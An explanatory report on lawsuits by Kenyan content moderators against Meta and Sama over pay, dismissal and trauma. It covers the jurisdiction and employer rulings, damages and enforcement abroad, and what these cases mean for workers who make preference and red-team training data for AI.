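# Labour lawsuits against content moderation and data annotation firms, and their influence on how AI training data is made

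## Who makes the data that AI models learn from, and under whose law?

People who review online posts or label data for AI systems have sued the companies that hire them, and often the technology companies those firms serve, over pay, dismissal, job status and psychological injury. Most of these lawsuits involve social media. AFP (2025) reported that moderators of Meta's platforms had brought legal action in several countries, including Spain, Kenya and Ghana. The best-known suits are Kenyan and had not reached trial by February 2026, when the labour court postponed a ruling, according to BHRRC's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. AI developers buy similar work, sometimes from the same firms, so the cases may affect how they obtain training data.

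A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, give useful answers and decline some requests. Human judgment enters mainly at this later stage.

### Four kinds of work

Content moderation means reviewing posts on a platform and deciding whether they break its rules. For example, a moderator watches a reported video of a street beating, checks it against the policy on graphic violence, and removes it or leaves it up. Annotation means attaching labels, ratings or corrections to data so that a model can learn from it. An annotator might draw a box around every pedestrian in a photograph used to train a self-driving car. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes workers who sort and annotate material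 used to train a model to write autopsy reports.

Moderation and annotation differ more in purpose than in the tasks workers perform, and the two overlap. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) point out that moderators' decisions form structured datasets, which platforms use to train automated detection systems. Some researchers class moderation as a specialised, near-real-time form of annotation, though it requires more interpretation of context than ordinary labelling.

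Two forms of annotation matter most for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Preference data record which of two or more model answers a person judged better. For example, a worker might read two drafts of a condolence letter and pick the warmer one. Red-team data consist of prompts written to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, the model's answers, and people's ratings of those answers. A red-teamer might pose as a novelist, ask a chatbot for an untraceable poison, and rate how dangerous the answer is. Moderators review what other people have posted, but *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) observes that red-teamers role-play with the model and help create the distressing material themselves.

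### From one comparison to a reward model

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a cold remedy, and the model produces two answers. Answer A tells the user to check whether the remedy already contains ibuprofen or a similar painkiller. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but only says yes. An annotator marks A as better, and the stored record contains the question, the winning answer and the losing one. Many projects also ask annotators to rate how much better the winning answer is, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers have often reduced this rating to which answer won before training.

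From many such records developers train a reward model, whose job is to give any answer a numerical score. Call the two scores here rA and rB. The usual formula linking scores to human choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula subtracts B's score from A's and converts the gap into the probability that a person prefers A. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A leads by two points, the probability is about 0.88, and if B leads by two, it is about 0.12. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because only the gap matters.

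Training reduces the mismatch between the reward model's prediction and the annotator's choice. Suppose the model at first gives answer B one point and answer A none, perhaps because B is longer. The formula then puts the chance of A winning at about 0.27, but the annotator chose A. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice, here about 1.31. To reduce it, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, which raises A's score relative to B's. Once A leads by two points, the penalty is about 0.13. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. Developers then use it to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

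If the annotator had been hurried and clicked B, the same calculation would have favoured B. The formula has no term for how long someone looked, what the job paid, or whether the question was clear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Even a careful label is only relative. Lambert explains that the chosen answer has to beat only the alternative on the screen, and both can be incorrect. Working conditions could therefore affect a model, though it is harder to establish how much they do.

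### From the lab to the worker

The people who make this data seldom work for the company that trains the model. Frontier labs (companies that train the most capable general AI models) commonly buy from data vendors, which supply labelled data or labelling staff. A vendor may employ workers itself, recruit freelancers through an online platform, or subcontract to a firm in an annotation-hosting country (one where the workers live, such as Kenya, Ghana or the Philippines). *Where does AI come from?* (2025), which compares data work in Europe, Africa and Latin America, treats this arrangement as ordinary outsourcing and offshoring, long practised in other global industries.

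The market for data work is large and murky. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 major firms across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, serving mostly North American and European clients. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 suppliers. Silva could use only public sources, so the true number is probably higher.

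The lab defines the task, and for preference data it also supplies the model whose answers the workers compare. In a typical purchase, as Lambert describes it, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions that cover many corner cases. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract of around $500,000, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. A lab can therefore closely control the content of the work and decide whether it is good enough without scheduling the workers' shifts.

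The vendor or subcontractor hires, trains, supervises and pays the workers, and runs the first round of quality checks. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes layers of team leaders and quality auditors, software that times each item, and accuracy targets of 98 to 99 per cent, with extra hours or dismissal for workers who miss them. The software may come from the vendor or the client. Some vendors build their own labelling platforms, while Microsoft has outside vendors' workers complete its tasks on an internal system.

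Employment contracts can give outsourcing companies wide discretion over workers' duties and bonuses. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) analysed documents from four workers at Sama, an American outsourcing company, and Teleperformance, a French one. Teleperformance's management could change duties as it saw fit. Both firms offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of monthly gross salary for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify.

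Responsibility for pay is the hardest to assign to a single company in the supply chain. The vendor sets wages, but it pays them out of a price negotiated with the client. Silva reports that one client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. A vendor that depends so heavily on one client has little power to negotiate a higher price. Participants in GIZ's African consultation said that layers of subcontracting made it difficult to identify who was responsible for wages, grievances or mental health care.

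### The local law

Workers generally fall under the labour law of the place where they work, even when the client is on another continent. Kenya, the source of the best-known cases, is an example.

Kenya's *Employment Act* (2007) defines an employee as a person employed for wages or a salary, and an employer as whoever entered into the contract of service, including that party's agent, foreman, manager or factor. These definitions suit a moderator with a salaried office job, but they fit poorly for an independent contractor, whom the law treats as self-employed and who lacks most employee protections.

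Workplace safety law instead depends on where people work. Kenya's *Occupational Safety and Health Act* (2007), also from Kenya Law, covers workers and everyone else lawfully present at a workplace. According to Sheriaplex's *Section 6 of Occupational Safety and Health Act CAP 236A*, the "occupier" must ensure the safety, health and welfare of all persons working there, and give them the information and training this requires. That wording covers moderators in an office, whichever company signed their contracts, but much less clearly covers a freelancer labelling images at home. Compensation for injuries falls under the *Work Injury Benefits Act*, which, in DREDF's copy, counts a principal as an employer and defines injury as personal injury, including any disease on an official schedule, so a claim for trauma has to qualify as a personal injury or a scheduled disease.

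Data protection law gives people rights over information about themselves, which can include their employment files. Kenya has had a Data Protection Act since 2019. African participants in the consultations for GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) called the Act an emerging regional benchmark, but thought it was limited in governing cross-border data flows and the early stages of AI production.

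Article 41 of Kenya's constitution, which ranks above these statutes, gives every person a right to fair labour practices and every worker the right to fair remuneration, reasonable working conditions, union membership and strikes (Kenya Law Reform Commission, *Labour relations*). The moderators in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) filed a constitutional petition. Such a petition can name a company that signed no contract with the workers, though the court must still decide whether the company owes them anything. Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* reports a Kenyan ruling that lets outsourced workers join unions and benefit from workplace collective agreements.

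### Three ways a court could change the data

A court could influence data production by raising the cost of a practice, by forcing disclosure, or by ordering a change in conditions.

The familiar way a lawsuit affects a firm is through cost. Courts award compensation, back pay and legal expenses. *Kenyan Employment Court rules that Meta must provide psychological care* (McLaughlin, 2023) reports that the court in the Arendse ruling ordered Meta and Sama to pay the costs of the moderators' application. A firm that expects repeated awards may decide that longer contracts or better support are cheaper. But the judge does not control who ends up bearing the cost. A vendor can absorb it, ask the client for a higher price or cut something else, and the client can leave. According to Silva, American workers at Appen, a vendor, helped to train Google's AI model, and their pay rose from $10 to $14.50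 an hour after complaints and organising. A year later Google ended the contract, then worth about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. Google cited efficiency, and the sequence does not prove that the raise was the reason, but it does show how exposed a vendor is to a buyer with other suppliers.

Disclosure matters because so much of the work is secret. The Sama non-disclosure agreements that Tighanimine and colleagues examined bound workers for five years after they left and covered even information about employees. Litigation can bring instructions, targets and client contracts into the open. Data protection law offers a cheaper route that need not start in court. With the researchers' help, five workers in Kenya and Nigeria requested their files from Sama and Teleperformance under the European Union's data protection regulation, which can apply to firms outside Europe when personal data flows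 into or out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, four of them obtained contracts or appointment letters, and two obtained non-disclosure agreements that Sama had not provided at hiring. One worker who had moderated content was officially a Swahili customer service representative, so courts and researchers who count moderators by job title could miss some. The right to one's own personal data presumably doesn't extend to the client's labelling instructions, which a court would have to order disclosed.

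The third way is a direct court order. In the Arendse case, the Kenyan labour court ordered Meta to provide psychological care to outsourced moderators and told public bodies to review the law on digital work, McLaughlin reports. This was an interim ruling, made before trial, so it did not settle who was right. Such orders vary in how directly they affect the data. Counselling can leave instructions and quotas unchanged. A cap on items per shift would give workers more time with each item, and a right to refuse certain material would change who judges it, so either could change the labels.

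### What moderation cases can tell us about AI training

Content moderation lawsuits are relevant to AI training data because the two industries overlap. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, describes Sama as a data annotation company with sites in Kenya and Uganda; Sama also moderated Facebook content. Two of the workers who co-wrote with Pidoux and colleagues were Facebook moderators there, and a third was a data labeller and quality analyst at the firm from 2019 to 2022. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) also finds Kenyan workers behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots. Some AI work is effectively content moderation. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming, described "a massive, third-party team" that labels harmful output from generative models.

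The harms of moderation and red-teaming probably overlap too, though the evidence is thinner. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) documents mental health problems among moderators and suggests that similar risks could arise in red-teaming, where workers face repeated exposure to harmful content, pressure and weak support. The study did not assess anyone before they started the job, so it cannot show that moderation caused the problems. Research on red-teamers was scarce when *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) appeared, and most of the argument that they face similar harms still relies on analogy with moderation.

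The analogy weakens as the task moves away from disturbing material. Someone who compares two condolence letters may have a good complaint about wages but none about trauma. The clients also differ. A social media platform needs decisions continuously and in many languages, while a lab buys data in bursts and can use AI models for some of the judging. Even so, according to Lambert, frontier labs still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

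The largest difference between the Kenyan moderators and many AI data workers may be their contracts. The moderators worked in offices for outsourcing companies on fixed-term contracts. Much AI data work goes through platforms such as Remotasks, whose owner, Scale AI, told SOMO that its contributors are independent contractors who choose their own hours and are paid per task. Even if a court ruled that Meta was the real employer of Sama's office staff, these freelancers would still have to prove that anyone employed them.

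## Can a Kenyan court try a foreign technology company?

A Kenyan court needs authority over Meta, an American company that says it has no presence in Kenya, before it can decide who employed Facebook's moderators. Judges have refused Meta's several requests to be dropped from the moderators' cases and its one request to throw out a related case about hate speech. But they have left the questions of whether Meta did business in Kenya or wronged anyone there for trial. A June 2023 interim ruling that treated Meta as the moderators' main employer no longer stands.

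### Two petitions from one office

Daniel Motaung, a South African, signed a contract with Sama in February 2019 to moderate Facebook posts in Nairobi. According to Kenya Law's *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), the job paid 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month, then about $600, and the contract said disputes would be decided in Kenyan courts under Kenyan law. Motaung later sued Sama, Meta Platforms Inc and Meta's Irish subsidiary on behalf of himself and the other Facebook moderators Sama had hired. Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023) dates his petition 9 May 2022, and he filed it the next day.

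Motaung complained of irregular pay, too little mental health support, union-busting, and violations of privacy and dignity (Mersie, 2022). Besides compensation, he asked the court to give outsourced moderators the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees, to protect their right to unionise, and to order an independent human rights audit of the office.

On 10 January 2023, Sama's managers told the Facebook moderators at a town-hall meeting that Meta did not want to renew its contract and that they would all lose their jobs. Many had moved to Kenya for the work, and some were refugees. On 20 March, 43 moderators led by Kiana Monique Arendse filed a second petition in the labour court. According to Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), they alleged that Meta and Sama had staged a sham redundancy of 260 people in retaliation for Motaung's earlier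 petition. They said that Meta had moved the work to another outsourcing company, Majorel, on condition that it hire nobody who had moderated for Sama. They also brought claims over low pay and psychological harm from the work.

Other moderators soon joined the case, but accounts differ on how many. Kenya Law's heading lists 183 petitioners in total, with one name appearing twice, while the judge writes in the opening paragraph that 183 people joined the original 43. The list is more likely to be correct.

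### Meta's objection

On 30 May 2022 Meta asked the labour court to remove it from Motaung's case. Its lawyers argued that both Meta companies were foreign and that neither was resident, domiciled or trading in Kenya. They added that Kenya's constitution did not bind the companies, that Motaung had no permission to serve court papers on them abroad, and that only Sama had signed a contract with him.

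Serving a defendant means delivering the court papers in the way the law prescribes. A claimant needs the court's permission, called leave, before serving a foreign company that does not trade in Kenya, and the court gains authority over the company only after service. The rule lists the situations in which a judge may grant leave, including when the foreign party is necessary or proper to a suit against somebody already served in Kenya. Outsourced work fits this description well, because the workers can sue the local contractor in Nairobi and add its foreign client to the suit.

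Motaung had not asked for leave. His lawyers thought he didn't need it because Meta already traded in Kenya, where it sold advertising, earned money from Kenyan users and paid Kenyan taxes.

Motaung could answer Meta's objection about missing permission by applying for it, but Meta's argument that the constitution did not bind it at all was a greater threat to his case. If the court accepted that argument, no application would help him, and any foreign client could avoid constitutional claims by putting a local contractor between itself and the workers.

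### What the labour court decided

On 6 February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri agreed with much of Meta's argument. He held that Motaung had to prove that the Meta companies traded in Kenya. Foreign companies that trade there must register and keep an office, and anyone can inspect the register. Motaung had relied mostly on unauthenticated internet printouts. According to Kenya Law, Gakeri was "not satisfied" that he had acquired jurisdiction over Meta.

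Gakeri kept Meta in the case anyway. Motaung maintained that Meta had assigned and supervised his work, and Gakeri regarded this claim as the foundation of the petition and a question to be decided on evidence. Dropping Meta over a procedural defect would have left that question unresolved, so he gave Motaung the chance to apply for leave. Motaung's lawyers later told the Court of Appeal that he had obtained leave and had served both companies by international courier and email.

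Meta's lawyers argued on appeal that a judge who finds he has no jurisdiction over a party must stop there, and cannot keep that party waiting while its opponent fixes its case.

The Arendse group avoided Motaung's difficulty by asking for leave at the outset. Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi granted it on the day they filed, after hearing only their side. He also issued interim orders that stopped the redundancies, barred Meta from replacing the moderators, and barred Majorel from rejecting applicants because they had worked for Sama. Four days later, Meta raised much the same objection as before, again without filing an affidavit, a sworn statement of its facts.

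Nderi therefore dealt with Meta's application as a preliminary objection, an argument that a claim must fail in law even if everything the other side alleges is true. He had to assume, as the moderators alleged, that Meta owned the software in which they worked, sent them the posts, wrote the rules, set their targets and tracked their time. In his ruling of 20 April 2023, he reasoned that on these facts the alleged violations had taken place in Kenya, so he would not be applying the constitution abroad. According to Kenya Law, he also held that someone with control and authority over other people can violate their rights without having a contract with them, so the lack of a contract between Meta and the moderators did not block the claim.

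Nderi also thought it "immaterial" whether the violations occurred in a physical or a virtual space within the court's jurisdiction. This remark is the most relevant part of the ruling for AI developers, because annotators also often work inside a client's software. But it is only a remark in an interim ruling, and Nderi left the questions of whether Meta was the moderators' employer and whether it had violated their rights for trial.

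### The Court of Appeal's narrow answer

Meta appealed against both rulings. Three judges of the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeals on 20 September 2024 (KECA 1262) and ordered Meta to pay costs.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), the judges thought that Meta had mislabelled its objection as one about jurisdiction, which is a court's power to hear a kind of case. They explained that Meta was really disputing facts: whether it ran a virtual business that reached Kenya, whether the alleged violations happened there, and whether it had employed the moderators. The judges left these questions for a full hearing, so they did not find Meta liable or even find that it had done business in Kenya. Sworn evidence from Meta would not have changed the result at this stage, because the questions were too central to the dispute to settle without a full hearing.

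The legal tests also favoured the moderators. Kenyan courts strike out a claim before trial only when it is plainly hopeless, and an appeal court overturns a judge's discretionary decision only when the judge has clearly gone wrong, so a weak claim can pass both tests.

Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, had asked the judges to go further. She cited an Australian decision that the American company Valve carried on business in Australia because it had many paying online customers there, and a Canadian decision that treated the line between physical and virtual presence as artificial. The judges adopted neither. They wrote that both sides had strayed into the merits of the case and that they would resist the temptation to do the same.

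The Court of Appeal was bolder about the interim orders. The labour court's rules limit an injunction granted after hearing one side to fourteen days, with one extension of the same length, but Nderi had extended his until he or a colleague could hear the application properly. The appeal judges upheld this, reasoning that a judge hearing a constitutional petition may grant whatever relief is appropriate and that Nderi had seen an apparent threat to the moderators' rights.

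Meta can fairly complain that if jurisdiction depends on facts that only a trial can establish, a foreign company must fight the whole case to learn whether the court had any power over it. But the company holds most of the evidence. Motaung had demanded documents about Meta's dealings with Sama, and his lawyers said that Meta did not produce them. A rule that made workers prove those dealings before trial would reward a company for withholding its records. The judges probably chose the better of two unattractive options, but their approach has been slow.

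### A hate-speech case built on the same office

The Nairobi review centre also led to a case against Meta in Kenya's High Court by petitioners who were not moderators. Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, both Ethiopian, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, filed it in December 2022 over posts that had spread during the war in Tigray. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified incitement and that Meta failed to take it down. The posts attacked Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, among others. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, writes that a group of men followed the professor home from his university and shot him dead three weeks after the first post.

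This time Meta did file an affidavit. In it, one of Meta's senior lawyers swore that Meta was a Delaware company with no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, and that its contractor there had stopped moderating in March 2023. She added that the events had happened in Ethiopia and that under Facebook's terms of service, disputes had to go to courts in California.

On 3 April 2025, Justice L. N. Mugambi refused to strike out the petition in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (Kenya Law, 2025). He reasoned that the case concerned acts or omissions by moderators based in Kenya that might affect human rights elsewhere, and that the High Court had power to consider them. He was not persuaded that the dispute was really about a contract. A party supporting the petitioners had quoted a July 2023 Court of Appeal ruling in the moderators' own litigation, which rejected as unarguable the claim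 that the constitution did not apply to Meta because it was foreign.

Gathimba reasonably reads the court as finding jurisdiction because the Nairobi centre was operating when the petitioners filed, but the point may not be settled. Mugambi sent the petition to the Chief Justice, who is to assign at least three judges. The weighty questions he listed include the court's jurisdiction over digital decisions made in Kenya that affect rights in other countries. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for argument about new evidence.

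Mugambi's reasoning would be hard to extend to harm done by an AI model. A moderator who leaves a post up has made a decision about that post, but a preference label is one of many thousands that together shape a reward model. Nobody could easily trace a chatbot's dangerous answer to a particular annotator in Nairobi. The labour rulings are easier to apply to annotation, because they depended on where people worked and who was said to control them, not on the work being moderation. A lab that had its annotation done in a Nairobi contractor's office, on software the lab controlled, could expect a similar refusal to drop it from a case before trial.

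### From mediation to cross-examination

While Meta's appeals were pending, the company and the moderators agreed to mediation in August 2023, according to BHRRC. MyJoyOnline reported that the talks collapsed that October.

The moderators had also accused the companies of contempt of court, or disobeying its orders. Nderi considered the matter in December 2023 and punished nobody. Bizcommunity reported that he gave Mutemi 45 days to amend the contempt petition and said the main case would get priority unless the parties settled. Foxglove, a British group that supports the moderators, replied that the moderators had won every substantive point so far. It singled out the June 2023 employer ruling, which no longer stands.

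The case then moved slowly. The postponement in February 2026 held up rulings on both petitions, and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported the moderators' frustration.

In April the court, which had by then joined the two petitions, ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for cross-examination on the affidavit she had filed for the company. Several people who had sworn affidavits for Sama and for the occupational safety authorities must also appear, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*. The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss an amended petition from Motaung and told both companies to answer it.

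The "setback" in the headline was only procedural. The court decided that lawyers should be able to question witnesses whose statements were in dispute. It did not find that O'Hanlon's affidavit was false or that the moderators' account was true.

The moderators say O'Hanlon's affidavit misleadingly claims that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Their petition describes software that recorded how long they spent on each item and used those times in calculating their pay. The Court of Appeal said a trial would have to settle facts like these, but Kenyan courts often decide constitutional petitions on written statements alone. Questioning a Meta director in person may reveal more about how the company ran the work than four years of argument over jurisdiction have.

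Capital FM reported that the court was expected to set a hearing date. Seven months later, the moderators had still received no compensation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a renewed appeal by The Oversight Lab, an African technology rights group, for compensation, investigations of the companies involved and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

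### The sums claimed

The Arendse petitioners each want 10 million shillings in aggravated damages for unfair labour practices, 20 million for violations of their constitutional rights and 20 million for damage to their mental health. That is 50 million shillings a person, or about $385,000 at 130 shillings to the dollar. For the 183 people on Kenya Law's list, the total is 9.15 billion shillings, about $70 million. The claim is worded to cover every moderator hired through Sama, and the same awards for the 260 whom the company planned to dismiss would total 13 billion shillings.

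They have also asked for a year's gross salary for unfair dismissal, a million shillings for each person whom Majorel would not hire, and the cost of lifelong treatment for mental health problems caused by the work. They want the difference between their pay and the 400,000 shillings a month they say they should have earned from the start. Motaung's contract paid less than a sixth of that amount. At his salary, a moderator would need about 69 years to earn 50 million shillings. So most of the money at stake is for the alleged harm to people's health and rights, and unpaid wages are a much smaller part.

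In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni (2026) reported on 3 August that another 30 former moderators had filed a claim for 3.6 billion shillings, an average of 120 million each. Their complaint covers moderation and some AI training work that used data captured through Meta's Ray-Ban glasses.

These are opening demands, and a court that found for the moderators could award far less.

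### Collecting the money in California or Ireland

A Kenyan court can seize property only in Kenya, where Meta says it has no infrastructure. The moderators have asked for most of the damages "jointly and severally", which would let them recover the full amount from any one of the companies held responsible. Being able to do so matters more now that Sama is in liquidation. To collect the money, they would probably have to pursue Meta Platforms Inc in California or Meta Platforms Ireland in Dublin.

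Foreign courts enforce final judgments, and the moderators have only interim ones. Nothing the Kenyan courts have decided so far would be worth trying to enforce abroad, except perhaps an award of legal costs.

The United States has no treaty with Kenya on enforcing judgments, so the moderators would rely on state law, which in California is the Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act. They would file a lawsuit there and show that the Kenyan judgment awarded a sum of money and was final, conclusive and enforceable in Kenya. The California court would not rehear the evidence about Nairobi. It would recognise the judgment unless Meta proved one of the statute's exceptions, and the moderators could then collect from Meta's bank accounts and other assets as if they had won in California. If a Kenyan appeal were still under way, the court could make them wait.

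Some exceptions require the court to refuse. Meta would succeed if it showed that Kenya's judicial system does not provide impartial tribunals or due process, or that the Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over the company. For other exceptions, such as fraud, inadequate notice or a conflict with California's public policy, the judge decides whether to refuse. The statute does not cover fines and penalties, and Meta might try to describe very large damages for constitutional violations as a penalty. That argument looks weak if the money would go to the injured people rather than the Kenyan state.

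Meta would probably dispute jurisdiction again as its main defence. Under the Californian statute, it is enough that the defendant appeared voluntarily in the foreign case, or that it had a business office in the country and the claim arose from business done through that office. Appearing only to contest jurisdiction does not count as voluntary. Meta first appeared under protest in Motaung's case, but it has since filed evidence about hiring and surveillance. The moderators could argue that Meta had therefore contested the merits, and Meta could answer that the Kenyan courts had left it no other way to press its objection. The statute's list of grounds for jurisdiction is not exhaustive, which helps the moderators.

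Enforcement may be harder in Ireland. The European Union's rules for enforcing judgments between member states do not cover a Kenyan judgment, so the moderators would have to sue for the money as a debt under Irish common law. The judgment would have to be final and for a definite sum, so an open-ended order to pay for lifelong treatment would not qualify until the Kenyan court had set the amount. Irish judges would also apply their own test of whether the Kenyan court had jurisdiction. Broadly, the defendant must have been present in Kenya, agreed to the jurisdiction of its courts or submitted to it by defending the case. In *Re Flightlease* (2012), the Irish Supreme Court declined to adopt a looser test based on a real and substantial connection between the dispute and the foreign country. Having users and advertising revenue in Kenya is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself, and a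 contractor's office counts as the client's presence only in limited circumstances.

The trial's findings about Meta's business in Nairobi could also affect whether a Kenyan judgment against Meta can be enforced abroad. If the court finds in detail that Meta ran the review centre through Sama, the moderators could cite that finding before a judge in California or Dublin. Meta could much more easily resist a judgment that relied only on Facebook's popularity in Kenya.

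California's statute and the Irish rules cover only orders to pay money. The Arendse petitioners also want their jobs back, notices affirming their right to speak out and form a union, and a mental health support system identical to the one at Meta's headquarters, covering "all data annotation work" as well as moderation. A Kenyan court would have to enforce orders for these other remedies itself, and it has little power over a company that no longer has work done in Kenya and does not plan to return.

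## Who is the employer when a contractor does the hiring?

No Kenyan court has finally decided whether Meta employed the Facebook moderators whom Sama hired. A labour judge found in June 2023 that it did, but the Court of Appeal set aside his entire ruling fifteen months later. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama is liquidating its assets. If Sama was their only employer, the moderators would have to claim against whatever is left of the firm.

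The 2023 ruling has no force today, but it shows how a judge could infer an employment relationship from a client's software. The moderators will presumably make much the same argument at trial.

### How Justice Ongaya reached Meta

In *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* [2023] KEELRC 1398, the moderators asked the Employment and Labour Relations Court for orders to protect their jobs until trial. Justice Byram Ongaya delivered the ruling on 2 June, while Justice Nderi, who normally handled the case, was on leave.

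Ongaya had little evidence from the companies. Meta's affidavit, from one of its lawyers in Ireland, was dated a month after Meta filed it, and he struck it out. He also struck out two affidavits from Majorel because the advocate who witnessed them had no current practising certificate. That left the moderators' accounts and a long affidavit from Annpeace Alwala, a Sama vice-president. Nobody gave him the contract under which Sama did Meta's work.

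On this material he found that Meta supplied five things:

- The tasks. Meta's review system, called SRT, sent the moderators each post to review.
- The rules, which were Facebook's Community Standards.
- The software. SRT belonged to Meta, and Alwala agreed that moderators could do the work only there.
- The performance measures. SRT recorded accuracy, average handling time and even bathroom breaks.
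- The pay. Meta provided the money and worked out what each moderator had earned, and Sama passed it on.

In Ongaya's view, Sama recruited and trained people, gave them an office and otherwise acted as a personnel department. He called the two Meta companies the "primary or principal employers" and Sama their agent.

The word "agent" comes from the Employment Act, whose definition of an employer includes the agent of whoever entered into the contract of service. So if Meta was the principal and Sama its agent, both were employers. But the definition only extends responsibility from an employer to its agents, not from a contractor to its client. Ongaya therefore first had to find that Meta had a contract of service with the workers, even though it had never given them one.

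For that step, Ongaya relied on an English case, Cable & Wireless v Muscat (2006). The judges held that an employment contract requires an obligation to provide paid work, an obligation to do it, and control. They also held that the wages may come through a third party. A court can therefore infer a contract from how people worked. He thought Meta owned the work, had to provide it, controlled it and paid for it.

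Two Kenyan cases that Ongaya quoted gave his conclusion less support. In one, Everret Aviation v Kenya Revenue Authority (2013), a High Court judge had written that control was no longer conclusive and that the paperwork and the method of payment were critical. The moderators' paperwork mostly pointed to Sama as the employer. Ongaya stressed that one moderator's offer email named no employer, but the letter extending her contract a year later described her as a moderator "with Samasource Delivery Center", and a Sama director had signed it. He concluded that Sama had signed on Meta's behalf.

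The other case, Opige v Bollore Africa Logistics (2022), involved a contractor that supplied workers to a logistics company. The labour court had the outsourcing agreement before it and held that the contractor, which admitted employing the workers, was their sole employer. Sama made the same admission, so Ongaya distinguished the cases mainly because he had no outsourcing contract before him. He accepted that Meta could outsource recruitment, personnel management and office space, but said it had to show how the deal divided an employer's duties. Because it had not, he held it responsible for all of them. His finding was therefore narrower than it is reputed to be, since a client that produced a detailed outsourcing contract could have argued that its case was more like Opige.

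Sama's account of its dealings with Meta was confusing. Alwala swore that the Kenyan firm had two contracts with Meta, one for moderation and one for annotation. In the next paragraph of her sworn statement, she said that Meta had hired Sama's parent company, which subcontracted the moderation to the Kenyan firm, and that the Kenyan firm therefore had no direct legal relationship with Meta.

### A workplace made of software

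Ongaya also relied on the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which binds the "occupier" of a workplace whether or not the occupier owns it. He reasoned that Meta owned and occupied the digital workspace where the moderators worked, so the Act bound it strictly, both as occupier and as employer.

This reasoning could apply more widely than the employment finding. A company can leave every hiring decision to a vendor and still own the software the workers use. If that ownership were enough, a lab that had people rate model answers in its own interface would owe them safety duties even if the vendor was plainly their only employer.

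The statute was not written for this, though. It defines an owner as the person who receives the rents or profits of premises, and the list of hazards in the 2005 rules on medical examinations doesn't cover digital work. Ongaya acknowledged that somebody would have to develop suitable standards "innovatively".

He also found that moderation was inherently hazardous and had already made some of the moderators ill. One woman testified that she stood up and screamed, without realising it, the first time she saw a killing on live video. The medical evidence was much thinner than the testimony. A psychiatrist had diagnosed one moderator, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, with insomnia, which he linked to her changing hours of sleep. The companies later told the appeal judges that this was the only medical report. Ongaya also inferred that Sama had acknowledged the danger by providing counsellors and offering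 a year of support after dismissal. That was a fair inference, but it could make a cautious vendor reluctant to offer counselling at all.

### What he ordered

Ongaya's main orders were to last until the trial had ended:

- Meta and Sama could not carry out the redundancies or worsen the moderators' terms, and contracts due to expire would continue.
- Meta could not use Majorel or any other contractor to replace the moderators, unless they kept their jobs on the same or better terms.
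- Meta and Majorel could not reject applicants for having worked at Sama, and none of the companies could retaliate over the lawsuit.
- Meta and Sama had to provide "proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care" in place of "wellness counselling".
- Meta and Sama had to regularise the immigration status of foreign moderators and protect them from deportation.
- Several public bodies had to review the law on digital work and report back.

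The order on care followed a dispute about what Sama already provided. Alwala described accredited counsellors on call at all hours, a session every two weeks, and insurance that paid up to 50,000 shillings (about $385) for outpatient treatment. The moderators replied that the counsellors were neither psychiatrists nor psychologists, that some sessions were in groups, and that they could not discuss the content they had seen.

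The restriction on replacing the workers was the most unusual order. A client's main power over a vendor is its ability to leave, and Ongaya let Meta leave only if the moderators kept their jobs. A similar order in annotation would stop a lab from moving a project to a cheaper vendor and abandoning the raters it had trained.

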